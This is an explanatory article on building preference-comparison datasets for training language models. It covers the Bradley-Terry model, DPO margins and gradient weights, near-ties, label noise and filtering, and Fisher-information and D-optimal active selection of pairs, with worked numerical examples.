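# Designing Preference Comparisons: Informative Pairs, Near-Ties and the Recording of Annotator Confidence and Agreement

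## How a choice between two answers trains a model

A preference comparison is a judgement between two answers to the same prompt. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads both and marks the better one. Developers train a language model on large numbers of these judgements so that its answers become more like the ones annotators chose and less like the ones they rejected. The method suits qualities that are hard to capture in a written rule, such as tone, tact or the right amount of caution. It also takes fairly little effort from the annotator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

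Anyone who builds a dataset of comparisons has to decide which pairs to show annotators and what to record besides the winner. These decisions matter because the standard training methods represent a considered judgement and a guess in the same form and, at first, give them the same weight. Following one pair from the prompt to the update of the model's parameters shows why.

Liu and colleagues take their example from PRISM, a collection of conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Answer A, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check recent sources. Answer B, from Flan-T5-XXL, gives only the name Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. The participant preferred A, and that choice is the label. The prompt, the two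 answers and the label make a preference pair, with A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. Its quality gap, meaning how much better one answer is than the other, is wide.

Two invented answers illustrate cases that the real pair does not. Answer C only names Ramaphosa. A and C form a near-tie, a pair whose quality gap is too small for an annotator to judge reliably, because some readers welcome A's advice to check and others find it clutter. Answer D is a broken answer, one that fails at a glance, because it repeats the words of the question until it hits the length limit.

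### From a label to a reward

The usual mathematical model of such choices goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

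The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. No lead, however large, gives certainty. In this model the quality gap is $r_A - r_B$, and a near-tie is a pair whose gap is close to zero.

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. They take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Then they adjust the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

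$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores A and B equally, this loss is 0.69. It drops to 0.13 if A scores two points higher than B, and rises to 2.13 if A scores two points lower. Training reduces the loss, so it raises A's score relative to B's.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so comparisons can identify only relative rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to the question about the president changes no probability. A label comparing A and C therefore cannot show whether both are good or both are poor.

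A second limitation is that the label does not record why the annotator preferred A. Suppose, as Liu and colleagues do for the simplest case, that the reward is a weighted sum of the features the network uses to represent an answer (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B). Fitting the reward model then amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Besides naming a different president, A is longer than B, uses full sentences and includes a caveat, and the single label counts in favour of all these differences. Length is a spurious difference here, because it is irrelevant to which answer is better, but the model can still learn to reward it. Correcting this requires other pairs in which the longer answer loses.

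Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the Bradley-Terry model fits a dataset if, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently from two separate sources. Making each chosen answer by editing the rejected one strongly violates this condition, and the model may then be wrong for the data, though training still settles on the closest Bradley-Terry approximation. In a synthetic test with about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the model fitted and 6.6 points where it did not, and more data would not have removed all of the second error. The basic model also assumes that every annotator chooses by the same hidden rewards, which is doubtful for A and C.

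Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals the real share of choices. If half of all annotators prefer A to C, the best prediction is 0.5, and the right reward difference is zero. So the Bradley-Terry model itself doesn't force a winner on a near-tie, but a dataset with only one label for the pair does, because one label amounts to a share of 100%.

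### Direct preference optimization

Once developers have a reward model, they can have the language model write new answers, score them, and reinforce those with high scores. The training objective is the average score minus a penalty, multiplied by a constant $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before preference training. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a language model that drifts far enough will produce bad answers that still get high scores.

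Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave out the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the objective just described. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The best possible model under that objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

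In words, it takes the reference model's probability for each answer and scales it up or down according to the reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. Solving for the reward, however, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[ \log Z(x) + \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

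The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a quantity that any developer can compute from the language model alone. This is the model margin, which measures how strongly the model in training already favours the chosen answer over the rejected one:

$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right], \qquad L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

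Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, before training, both the model and its reference give the long answer A a log-probability of −40 and the short answer B a log-probability of −6. B is far more probable, but the margin is zero because it measures only how far each answer has moved from its own starting point. If training then raises A to −38 and lowers B to −12, the margin becomes 0.1 × (2 + 6) = 0.8, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37.

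The margin would be the same if A had *lost* 2 and B had lost 10. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the core issues with DPO is that in practice the probability of both answers often falls, with the rejected answer's falling further, and it is unclear where the freed probability goes.

To see how hard a pair pushes, one has to look at the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training makes to the parameters. For one pair it is

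$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

The bracket sets the direction: make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the gradient weight. At the start of training the model is normally a copy of its reference, so every margin is zero and every gradient weight is $\sigma(0)$, or one half. The pair in which A beats B pushes with weight one half. So does the pair in which A beats C, and so would its reverse if the annotator had been in a terser mood. (The bracket varies in size from pair to pair, so the parameters need not move equally far. But nothing in it measures quality either.)

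If ten annotators split five to five over A and C and all ten labels enter the data, their pushes cancel at a margin of zero. With a single label, nothing cancels the push, so the near-tie adds noise by moving the model towards or away from caveats on one annotator's whim. Because $-\log \sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, further passes over the same data push the model the same way. A large dataset will contain whims in both directions, which may cancel on average, but they still slow learning. If the annotators' whims tend to favour the same kind of answer, they also leave the model with a lasting bias.

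Later in training the weights spread out, but they depend on the model's margin, not directly on the quality gap. A margin of 0.8 lowers the weight to 0.31. A margin of −2, where the model firmly favours the answer marked as rejected, raises it to 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues intended this, since the model has more to learn from a pair it orders wrongly, and in their experiments a version without the weighting could make the language model degenerate. But the formula also raises the weight when the model is right and the label is wrong. If a participant had clicked on Zuma by accident, that pair would gain weight as the model learned from other pairs to prefer correct names. Lambert's complaint that DPO treats every pair with equal weight is therefore imprecise about the gradient but accurate about the data, because the loss does not distinguish a label of "slightly better" from a label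 of "far better".

### What a bare label leaves out

Discussions of preference data tend to use the word "better" for several quantities without distinguishing them. The table defines six of them, using the answers about the South African president as an example.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gap | How much better one answer is than the other, in truth or by an outside score | Wide between A and B, close to nil between A and C |
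| Model margin | How strongly the model in training already favours the chosen answer | Zero for both of those pairs before the first update |
| Preference strength | How much better the annotator says the chosen answer is | "C is slightly better than A" |
| Confidence | How sure the annotator is of the choice | The same annotator is certain that C is better, if only slightly |
| Stability | Whether the same annotator makes the same choice on seeing the pair again | A reader who dislikes caveats picks C over A again a month later |
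| Agreement | Whether different annotators make the same choice | Another reader picks A both times, so both are stable and they disagree |

An annotator can also have a strong preference but little confidence in it. For example, an annotator who half remembers that Zuma resigned may think A is *much* better than B if he did, but not be at all sure that he did.

Public datasets often record none of this. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open datasets for DPO and found that some record only which answer won, not by how much. The study also scored both answers of every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The fifth consisted of programming tasks, where a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to spot. The reward model also makes mistakes, so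 a conflict with its scores does not prove a label wrong, though a second reward model led to similar findings. When a dataset records only the winner, readers cannot tell how many of these conflicts are labeling errors, near-ties or differences of taste.

### Preference data beside other rewards

As of 2026, comparisons are one of several training signals. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the result, for example by running tests on code or comparing a sum with the known answer. For tasks that a program can't check this way, developers use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a rubric as breaking the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, which a language model judges one by one before a formula combines the judgments into a single reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on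 verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

Preference data is still used alongside both. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA lists reinforcement learning from human feedback alongside verifiable rewards in the training of its larger model. Liu and colleagues likewise regard verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because a checker usually captures a narrow part of quality. In the running example, a program could confirm the president's name but could not determine whether the user wanted the caveat.

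Developers have changed how they use the pairs, however. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses human preference data to train a generative reward model, a language model that judges answers by writing text. This model then compares every pair of answers that the model in training produces for a prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such judges generalize better than traditional Bradley-Terry reward models. NVIDIA trained its own judge against recorded rankings and helpfulness scores, so the weight of one half does not carry over to it directly. Rubrics can also depend on pairs. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric generator and the judge that applies the rubrics by whether their verdict matches the recorded preference, so a careless label on A and C would affect the rubric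 too.

DPO is also still widely used, and Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with it. Most of the popular DPO datasets now contain a strong language model's judgments instead of a person's. This makes labels cheap and shifts the effort from collecting comparisons to choosing them.

### Four views on which pairs to collect

Some people prefer pairs with a clear difference, like A and B, because a wide quality gap makes it likely that the label is right and pushes the model in the right direction. Others prefer close calls, because a comparison with a predictable result carries little information about the rewards (in the statistical sense of Fisher information), so they want annotators to spend their time where the outcome is in doubt. A third group cares less about the size of the gap than about its content, and wants to control what differs so that a label based on the president's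 name cannot also reward length. A fourth group wants to record near-ties as ties, using a third option on the annotator's form and a preference model that allows for ties.

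## The case for pairs with a clear difference in quality

One argument for pairs with a clear difference in quality is that annotators mislabel them less often. In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the worse of two answers with probability $1-\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the quality gap. The annotator is wrong 45% of the time when the gap is 0.2, which is little better than chance, and 12% of the time when the gap is 2.

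Suppose a team collects 10,000 pairs with one label each, and that 3,000 of them have the small gap and 7,000 the large one. The expected counts are:

| | 3,000 near-ties (gap 0.2) | 7,000 clear pairs (gap 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,350 | 834 |
| Right labels | 1,650 | 6,166 |
| Right minus wrong | 300 | 5,332 |

The near-ties make up 30% of the data but about 62% of the wrong labels. If the team discards them, the share of wrong labels falls from 22% to 12%, and the team loses little. All pairs start with the same gradient weight, so a wrong label roughly cancels a right one, and the near-ties contribute only about 5% of the surplus of right labels over wrong ones. Asking more people to label the near-ties would be expensive, because with independent votes at these odds, about 140 annotators would have to judge a near-tie before their majority was as reliable as one person's label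 on a clear pair.

The count overstates the damage in one respect, because a wrong label on a near-tie teaches the model to prefer an answer that is only slightly worse. If each wrong label is weighted by the gap in quality between its two answers, near-ties account for 14% of the harm instead of 62%. Anyone who wants to discard near-ties therefore has to assume that such a label does more harm than the gap within its own pair would suggest. One reason to believe this is that a label that puts C (the bare "Ramaphosa") above A (the same name with advice to check) trains the model against caveats in general, and on a question about drug doses a missing caveat may matter a great deal. Experiments would be needed to find out how often this happens.

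### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what the model already writes. They compared preference training with supervised finetuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They hypothesized that for some natural pairs, imitating the chosen answers doesn't help the model, but preference training on the same pairs teaches it to write better answers than the chosen ones.

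Their simplest test defines quality as the number of sections with a heading in bold type. The model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Average sections the model writes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
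| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections lowered its average number of sections towards three. Training it instead to prefer three sections to two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The model learned from these pairs that more sections were better, but nothing in them showed where to stop. When both answers in each pair had three sections, the average barely changed from its starting value.

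This result supports discarding ties, since the model learned nothing from the ties. It is weaker evidence for *wide* gaps. The difference between two sections and three is small, and the labels worked because they were all correct. In terms of the arithmetic above, the gap was narrow but there was no noise. The equal pairs also did no visible harm, though the researchers measured only the number of headings.

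The effects were smaller with real answers but went the same way. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, and removed every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in a public chatbot ranking. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 59.0. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, imitation lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1 and DPO raised it to 64.5. In another test, training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's raised its average to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the average to 63.2.

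The gain was larger for a model that had not yet had any preference training. Tülu 3's developers, who documented the model openly, built its preference data by taking answers mostly from strong models and having GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues started with the 8B version from before preference training and used the same prompts, but no judge. For each of about 265,000 prompts, they marked the answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as chosen and the answer from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected. Training on these pairs raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

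The labelling rule is crude. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it agreed with the rule on only 80.5% of them, so about one label in five was wrong by GPT-4o's judgment. Yet training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, no better than training on the rule's labels. This is a problem for the argument from wrong labels, because a dataset with nearly as many doubtful labels as the invented one above trained the model as well as a relabelled one did. However, GPT-4o makes mistakes too. It probably favours longer answers, and one of the benchmarks penalizes length. Advocates of clear differences can also reply that the average gap was wide enough to outweigh the errors.

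A mathematical model by Geng and colleagues shows how that could work. It replaces prompts with random points in $d$ dimensions and answers with yes-or-no labels. A student and two teachers each classify the points using a vector of weights, and the accuracy of each depends only on the cosine between its vector and the true one, $\theta^*$. Call these cosines $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse one. The student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel exactly. Where they disagree, the better teacher is sometimes the one who is wrong. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction

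$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

This difference always points partly towards $\theta^*$, however poor both teachers are, as long as one is better than the other. It also carries the teachers' errors along with it. The student improves if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 N > 0$$

where $N$ measures how far the teachers' errors happen to line up with the student's own. The first term is the useful signal, and it grows with the gap. $N$ is usually small when $d$ is large, because random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular.

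For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs to help the student. If the weaker teacher has 69% accuracy instead, the same formula gives about 160,000 dimensions. The formula gives a guarantee, so training may succeed with fewer. The guarantee requires more dimensions when the gap is narrow because narrowing the gap weakens the signal without reducing the accidental errors.

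### How far the benefit of a wider gap goes

Geng and colleagues then tested different gaps by pairing each of the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with every other. This gave 21 datasets, always with the larger model's answer as the chosen one. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5, and each dataset's gap was the difference between its two models' average ratings. The trained Tülu model's score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fits the same trend, although its developers made it very differently.

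Some datasets did not follow the trend. The one with chosen answers from the 1.5B model helped less than the size of its gap would suggest, perhaps because those answers were so much weaker than Tülu's own. Pairing answers from the 72B model with answers from the 32B or 14B model left Tülu worse than before training. In both cases, the probability of the chosen answers fell along with that of the rejected ones, and the researchers suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour. They leave open the question of what besides size makes a gap useful.

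The 0.55 figure is a difference between averages on a judge's scale, so it is not comparable to the 0.2 and the 2 in the Bradley-Terry example, and it is not a cutoff for single pairs. A smaller model sometimes writes the better answer, so even a dataset with a wide average gap can contain near-ties and reversed pairs. The experiment compares whole datasets with one another, but supporting the proposal to discard near-ties would require comparing the same dataset with and without them.

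A model that gives much better answers overall can also be worse in a particular respect. After training on the successful Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B model, which supplied the chosen answers, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, scoring 57.6 against 71.1. Geng and colleagues think this explains part of the drop. The choice of prompts may also explain some of it, since training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered the score to 79.1.

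### Filtering by an outside score

Developers can score the answers in an existing dataset with a reward model or a judge and drop the pairs that fail some test. Djuhera and colleagues did this with the scores from their comparison of five open datasets, and built a sixth, UltraMix, from the pairs that passed.

Score differences in HelpSteer, one of the five datasets, cluster around zero, which is the pattern the researchers wanted to avoid. Training on HelpSteer raised a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks only from 50.1 to 50.4, while training on TuluDPO, the preference data from Tülu 3, raised it to 54.0. The narrow gaps may not be the cause, because HelpSteer is also small, and a language model rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse.

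UltraMix includes a pair only if the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The prompt must also be well written and not trivially easy, and the chosen answer must meet a minimum score. The first version had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, and did slightly better, with 54.2 against 54.0 for Llama and 60.5 against 59.6 for a Qwen model.

The reward model's test here checks only whether the preferred response scores higher, not by how much. A perfect version of the test would remove every mislabelled pair from the invented dataset of 10,000 pairs but keep 1,650 correctly labelled near-ties. A real reward model will be least reliable on near-ties. UltraMix is therefore evidence for removing pairs whose label looks wrong, but only indirect evidence for removing near-ties. Its gain also came from several filters combined, since Djuhera and colleagues report that no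 single one was enough.

*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reading scanned documents, filtered its pairs more severely. The team collected five transcriptions of each page, which gave ten possible pairs per page and 237,260 in all. A language model scored every transcription for accuracy and completeness, among other things, and the team used the scores to select 49,170 pairs, or 21%. They kept broken answers on the rejected side to stop their models from repeating themselves until they hit the length limit. In one model, DPO on these pairs cut such failures from 1.61% of test pages to 0.20%. The team reports no comparison with unfiltered pairs, so it is unclear how much the filter contributed. The task also suits this approach unusually well, since a page has one correct transcription and a judge can see how far each attempt falls short of it.

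### Pairs that are too difficult for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reported much larger gains from discarding pairs. They split a dataset randomly into two halves, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this for three random splits, averaged the losses for each pair, and ranked the pairs by difficulty, counting those with higher losses as more difficult. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easier half of the data and trains on it from easy to hard. Models learned the pairs in much the same order even with different random seeds and training data, so the ranking does not depend on one particular run.

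On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a Mistral 7B model had a win rate of 12.5% after DPO on all pairs and 28.9% after DPO on the easier half. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 15.5% and 25.3%. Some of the gain comes from longer answers, which the method tends to favour, and correcting for length reduces Llama's gain from 9.8 points to 6.7. The team also chose to keep 50% of the pairs after seeing results on the same benchmark's prompts, although with a different judge. But the method also improved Llama's score on a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 15.9% to 24.1%.

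This does not directly support wide gaps, because a high loss on an unseen pair means that a model trained on similar pairs favours the rejected answer. A near-tie should have a margin near zero and a loss near 0.69, which is lower than the loss on pairs the model orders wrongly. Gao and colleagues compared the quality gaps in easy and difficult pairs, using scores from a reward model and from GPT-4, and found that the distributions largely overlapped. They select pairs by the model's margin, which also matters to the case for close calls.

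It is not settled why the difficult pairs do harm. Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. Among Qwen 2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% did not help, so they conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause. But reversing the whole group also corrupts every correct label in it, which could hide any gain from fixing the wrong ones. Among the three most difficult pairs they print, they judge two to be mislabelled, each with a long, chatty answer marked as better than a short, direct one. Part of the benefit of dropping difficult pairs may therefore come from removing wrong labels, and that part would fit the argument for clear differences.

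### What a filter removes along with the noise

The main objection to filtering out doubtful pairs is that they are more common on prompts where reasonable people differ or the task is hard. Labels on these prompts are less certain, and the two responses are often closer in quality. A filter that treats all pairs alike will therefore remove more of these prompts than simple ones, which reduces the model's practice on the prompts where it needs more.

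Both teams that filtered general-purpose data had a similar problem. Djuhera and colleagues found that requests for information made up 28.5% of the first version of UltraMix, compared with 48.6% of TuluDPO, and that reasoning tasks made up 5.8%, compared with 19.0%. Models trained on this version followed instructions slightly less well than those trained on TuluDPO and did worse on code. The requirement for well-written prompts may have caused some of this, so the test on rewards is not necessarily responsible. Selective DPO led to a larger drop on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Mistral scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after training on the easier half of the data. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the loss of mathematical examples, which tend to be difficult, and partly to format, because the model often gave the right number in a conversational style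 that the benchmark does not accept.

In response, they suggest loosening the cutoff. When Mistral was trained on the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50%, its GSM8K score recovered to 28.6%, and its average over six benchmarks reached 62.1, compared with 60.5 for DPO on all the pairs. They also suggest adding mathematical examples or using a larger model. Gemma 2 9B lost less than a point on GSM8K under the same treatment.

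Djuhera and colleagues repaired UltraMix by restoring pairs for particular types of task. They added back 17,000 math and code pairs in which the reward model still ranked the chosen response above the rejected one, then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only of average quality. The average scores rose to 56.0 for Llama and 62.1 for Qwen, and instruction-following scores overtook those of TuluDPO. A developer can apparently keep that ranking requirement and still protect a type of prompt, provided someone checks what the filter has removed.

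Developers can also discard a hard prompt's pair but keep the prompt and create a new pair with a clearer difference. Geng and colleagues kept Tülu's prompts and created a gap by having a smaller model write the rejected answer. For contested prompts, however, replacing the pair loses information. If a developer replaces the pair of A and C with the pair of A and B, the model learns to name Ramaphosa instead of Zuma but still learns nothing about whether users want the caveat. Those who favour clear differences can accept that loss, since one person's label on A and C would not have settled the question either.

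## The case for close calls

A reward model trained on many comparisons may predict that 98% of annotators will prefer answer A, which names the right president, to answer B, which names the wrong one. If a developer pays one more annotator to compare them, that annotator will almost certainly choose A, and the model will hardly change. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken such a comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

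The case for close calls depends on how much information a label provides, so the high share of wrong labels on near-ties does not refute it by itself. Fisher information, a statistical measure of how precisely an observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity, makes the argument exact and also shows that some close calls provide almost no information.

### How much one comparison teaches

Take again the simplest reward, a weighted sum of an answer's features, and call the unknown weights $\theta$. Let $v$ be the features of the first answer minus those of the second. The quality gap is then $\theta^\top v$, and the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is $p = \sigma(\theta^\top v)$. Write $z = 1$ if the annotator does prefer it and $z = 0$ if not. The log-likelihood of the choice and its gradient with respect to the weights are

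$$\ell = z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p), \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \ell = (z-p)\,v$$

The gradient is the surprise, $z-p$, multiplied by the feature difference. Fisher information is the expected value of this gradient times its own transpose. Only the surprise is random, and its expected square is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $p(1-p)$. So one comparison contributes

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[(z-p)^2\big]\, v v^\top = p(1-p)\, v v^\top$$

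The information from independent comparisons adds up. With many comparisons, the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the choice is. It peaks at 0.25 when the annotator is equally likely to pick either answer, and falls to 0.105 at a gap of 2 and to 0.018 at a gap of 4. The other factor, the outer product $vv^\top$, is a matrix containing the product of every pair of entries of $v$. It grows with the square of the difference between the answers and determines which weights the comparison can help estimate. If the answers do not differ in some feature, the corresponding entries are zero and the label provides no information about that feature's weight.

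### Near-duplicates and trade-offs

Because of the second factor, two pairs can be equally hard to call but differ greatly in value. Suppose only two features matter for the question about the president, caution about outdated information and brevity, and each has a weight of 1. Answer A, which advises checking recent sources, is two points more cautious than the bare answer C but two points less brief, so the feature difference is $(2, -2)$ and the gap is zero. If we instead compare A with a copy in which one changed word makes the advice slightly firmer, the feature difference is $(0.1, 0)$ and the gap is 0.1. The table adds a clear pair, in which one answer is two points better on both features, and summarizes each matrix by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries.

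| Pair | Feature difference | Gap | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Information (trace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 0.0025 |
| Trade-off | (2, −2) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.0 |
| Clear pair | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.14 |

The trade-off carries about 800 times as much information as the near-duplicate, although both are close to 50/50. It carries 14 times as much as the clear pair, whose answers are just as far apart in features. The clear pair still carries more than 50 times as much as the near-duplicate. The argument for close calls therefore supports collecting trade-offs, and a developer who only looks for pairs with $p$ nearest to 0.5 may fill the dataset with near-duplicates.

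### Choosing pairs by D-optimality

The trace alone is not a good guide to a whole dataset. Labels on the trade-off show how the weight on caution compares with the weight on brevity, but if both weights rose by one point, the gap would still be zero, so even a thousand such labels would leave the sum of the two weights unknown.

D-optimal selection, a method from classical experimental design, avoids this by maximizing the determinant of the summed information matrix. The determinant is the product of the information along the matrix's principal directions, so it is zero whenever the comparisons provide no information along one of them. Rescaling a feature doesn't change which set of pairs has the largest determinant, though it can change which has the largest trace.

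Suppose a developer chooses one pair at a time from a pool that holds many pairs of each of the three types above. The starting matrix is the identity matrix, which represents a vague prior guess about the weights and has a determinant of 1. Adding a near-duplicate raises the determinant to 1.0025, a clear pair to 1.14 and a trade-off to 3, so the trade-off comes first. Each further trade-off adds less information than the one before, because the developer already knows more about that comparison of weights. The seventh multiplies the determinant by 1.15. An eighth would multiply it by 1.133 and a clear pair by 1.141, so the eighth choice is a clear pair, even though this criterion is the one that best expresses the case for close calls.

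A neural network's reward is not a weighted sum of known features, so Shen and colleagues apply the method to its last layer, which is one:

1. They run both answers of each candidate pair through the current reward model and take the numbers that enter its last layer as the features.
2. They compute $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,vv^\top$ for each pair, with the model's predicted probability $\hat p$ in place of the unknown $p$.
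3. They look for the batch of pairs whose summed matrix has the largest determinant. There are far too many possible batches to check, so they add up the matrices of the whole pool, calculate how sensitive the determinant is to each pair's weight in the sum, and keep the pairs with the largest effect.
4. They obtain labels for the batch, retrain the whole reward model and start again.

The sensitivity in step 3 is proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,v^\top M^{-1} v$, where $M$ is the summed matrix of the pool. A pair scores highly if its outcome is uncertain and its answers differ in a way that is rare in the pool. One version also counts the information in earlier labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes a greedy alternative that, as in the example above, repeatedly takes the single pair that raises the determinant most. This avoids filling the batch with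 very similar pairs, which can happen in step 3 because each pair's score ignores the other pairs in the batch.

### Tests of active selection

Active selection lets the current model determine which pairs annotators see next. Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of doing this on two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with answers from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs for labelling from 20,000 candidates. The researchers then checked how well the reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked answer was.

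The two D-optimal versions learned more from the same number of labels than the other methods, and their results varied less across five random seeds. They did best with small batches and frequent retraining. In a two-dimensional illustration, choosing the pairs closest to 50/50 behaved much like random choice, while choosing the pairs with the largest predicted differences compared a few extreme points with many others. Picking 50/50 pairs improved most when the researchers also allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts. This may be because evenly matched answers to different prompts are rarely near-duplicates, but the experiments did not test that.

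All the experiments used existing reward models instead of human annotators, so they contain none of the disagreement found among people. The method also needs features that represent what people care about. Liu and colleagues add that such designs rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

Picking the most even pairs works better where near-duplicates cannot occur. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) rank a fixed set of items, such as school essays, each with its own score and no shared features. Here $v$ has the same length for every pair, so the pairs differ in trace only through $p(1-p)$. In their simulations, choosing pairs by the uncertainty of their outcomes recovered the ranking best at low and moderate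 noise. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to separate the items' estimated scores did better.

Two studies of language models count against the case for close calls, or at least against the effort of seeking them out. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt and compared several rules for choosing which two answers a language model should judge. One rule took the pair whose outcome the reward model was least sure about, regardless of predicted quality. Two new rules favoured pairs with a large predicted quality gap while allowing for uncertainty, and these gave better datasets on average. They also produced better reward models, which weakens the possible objection that the best data for estimating a reward need not be the best data for DPO.

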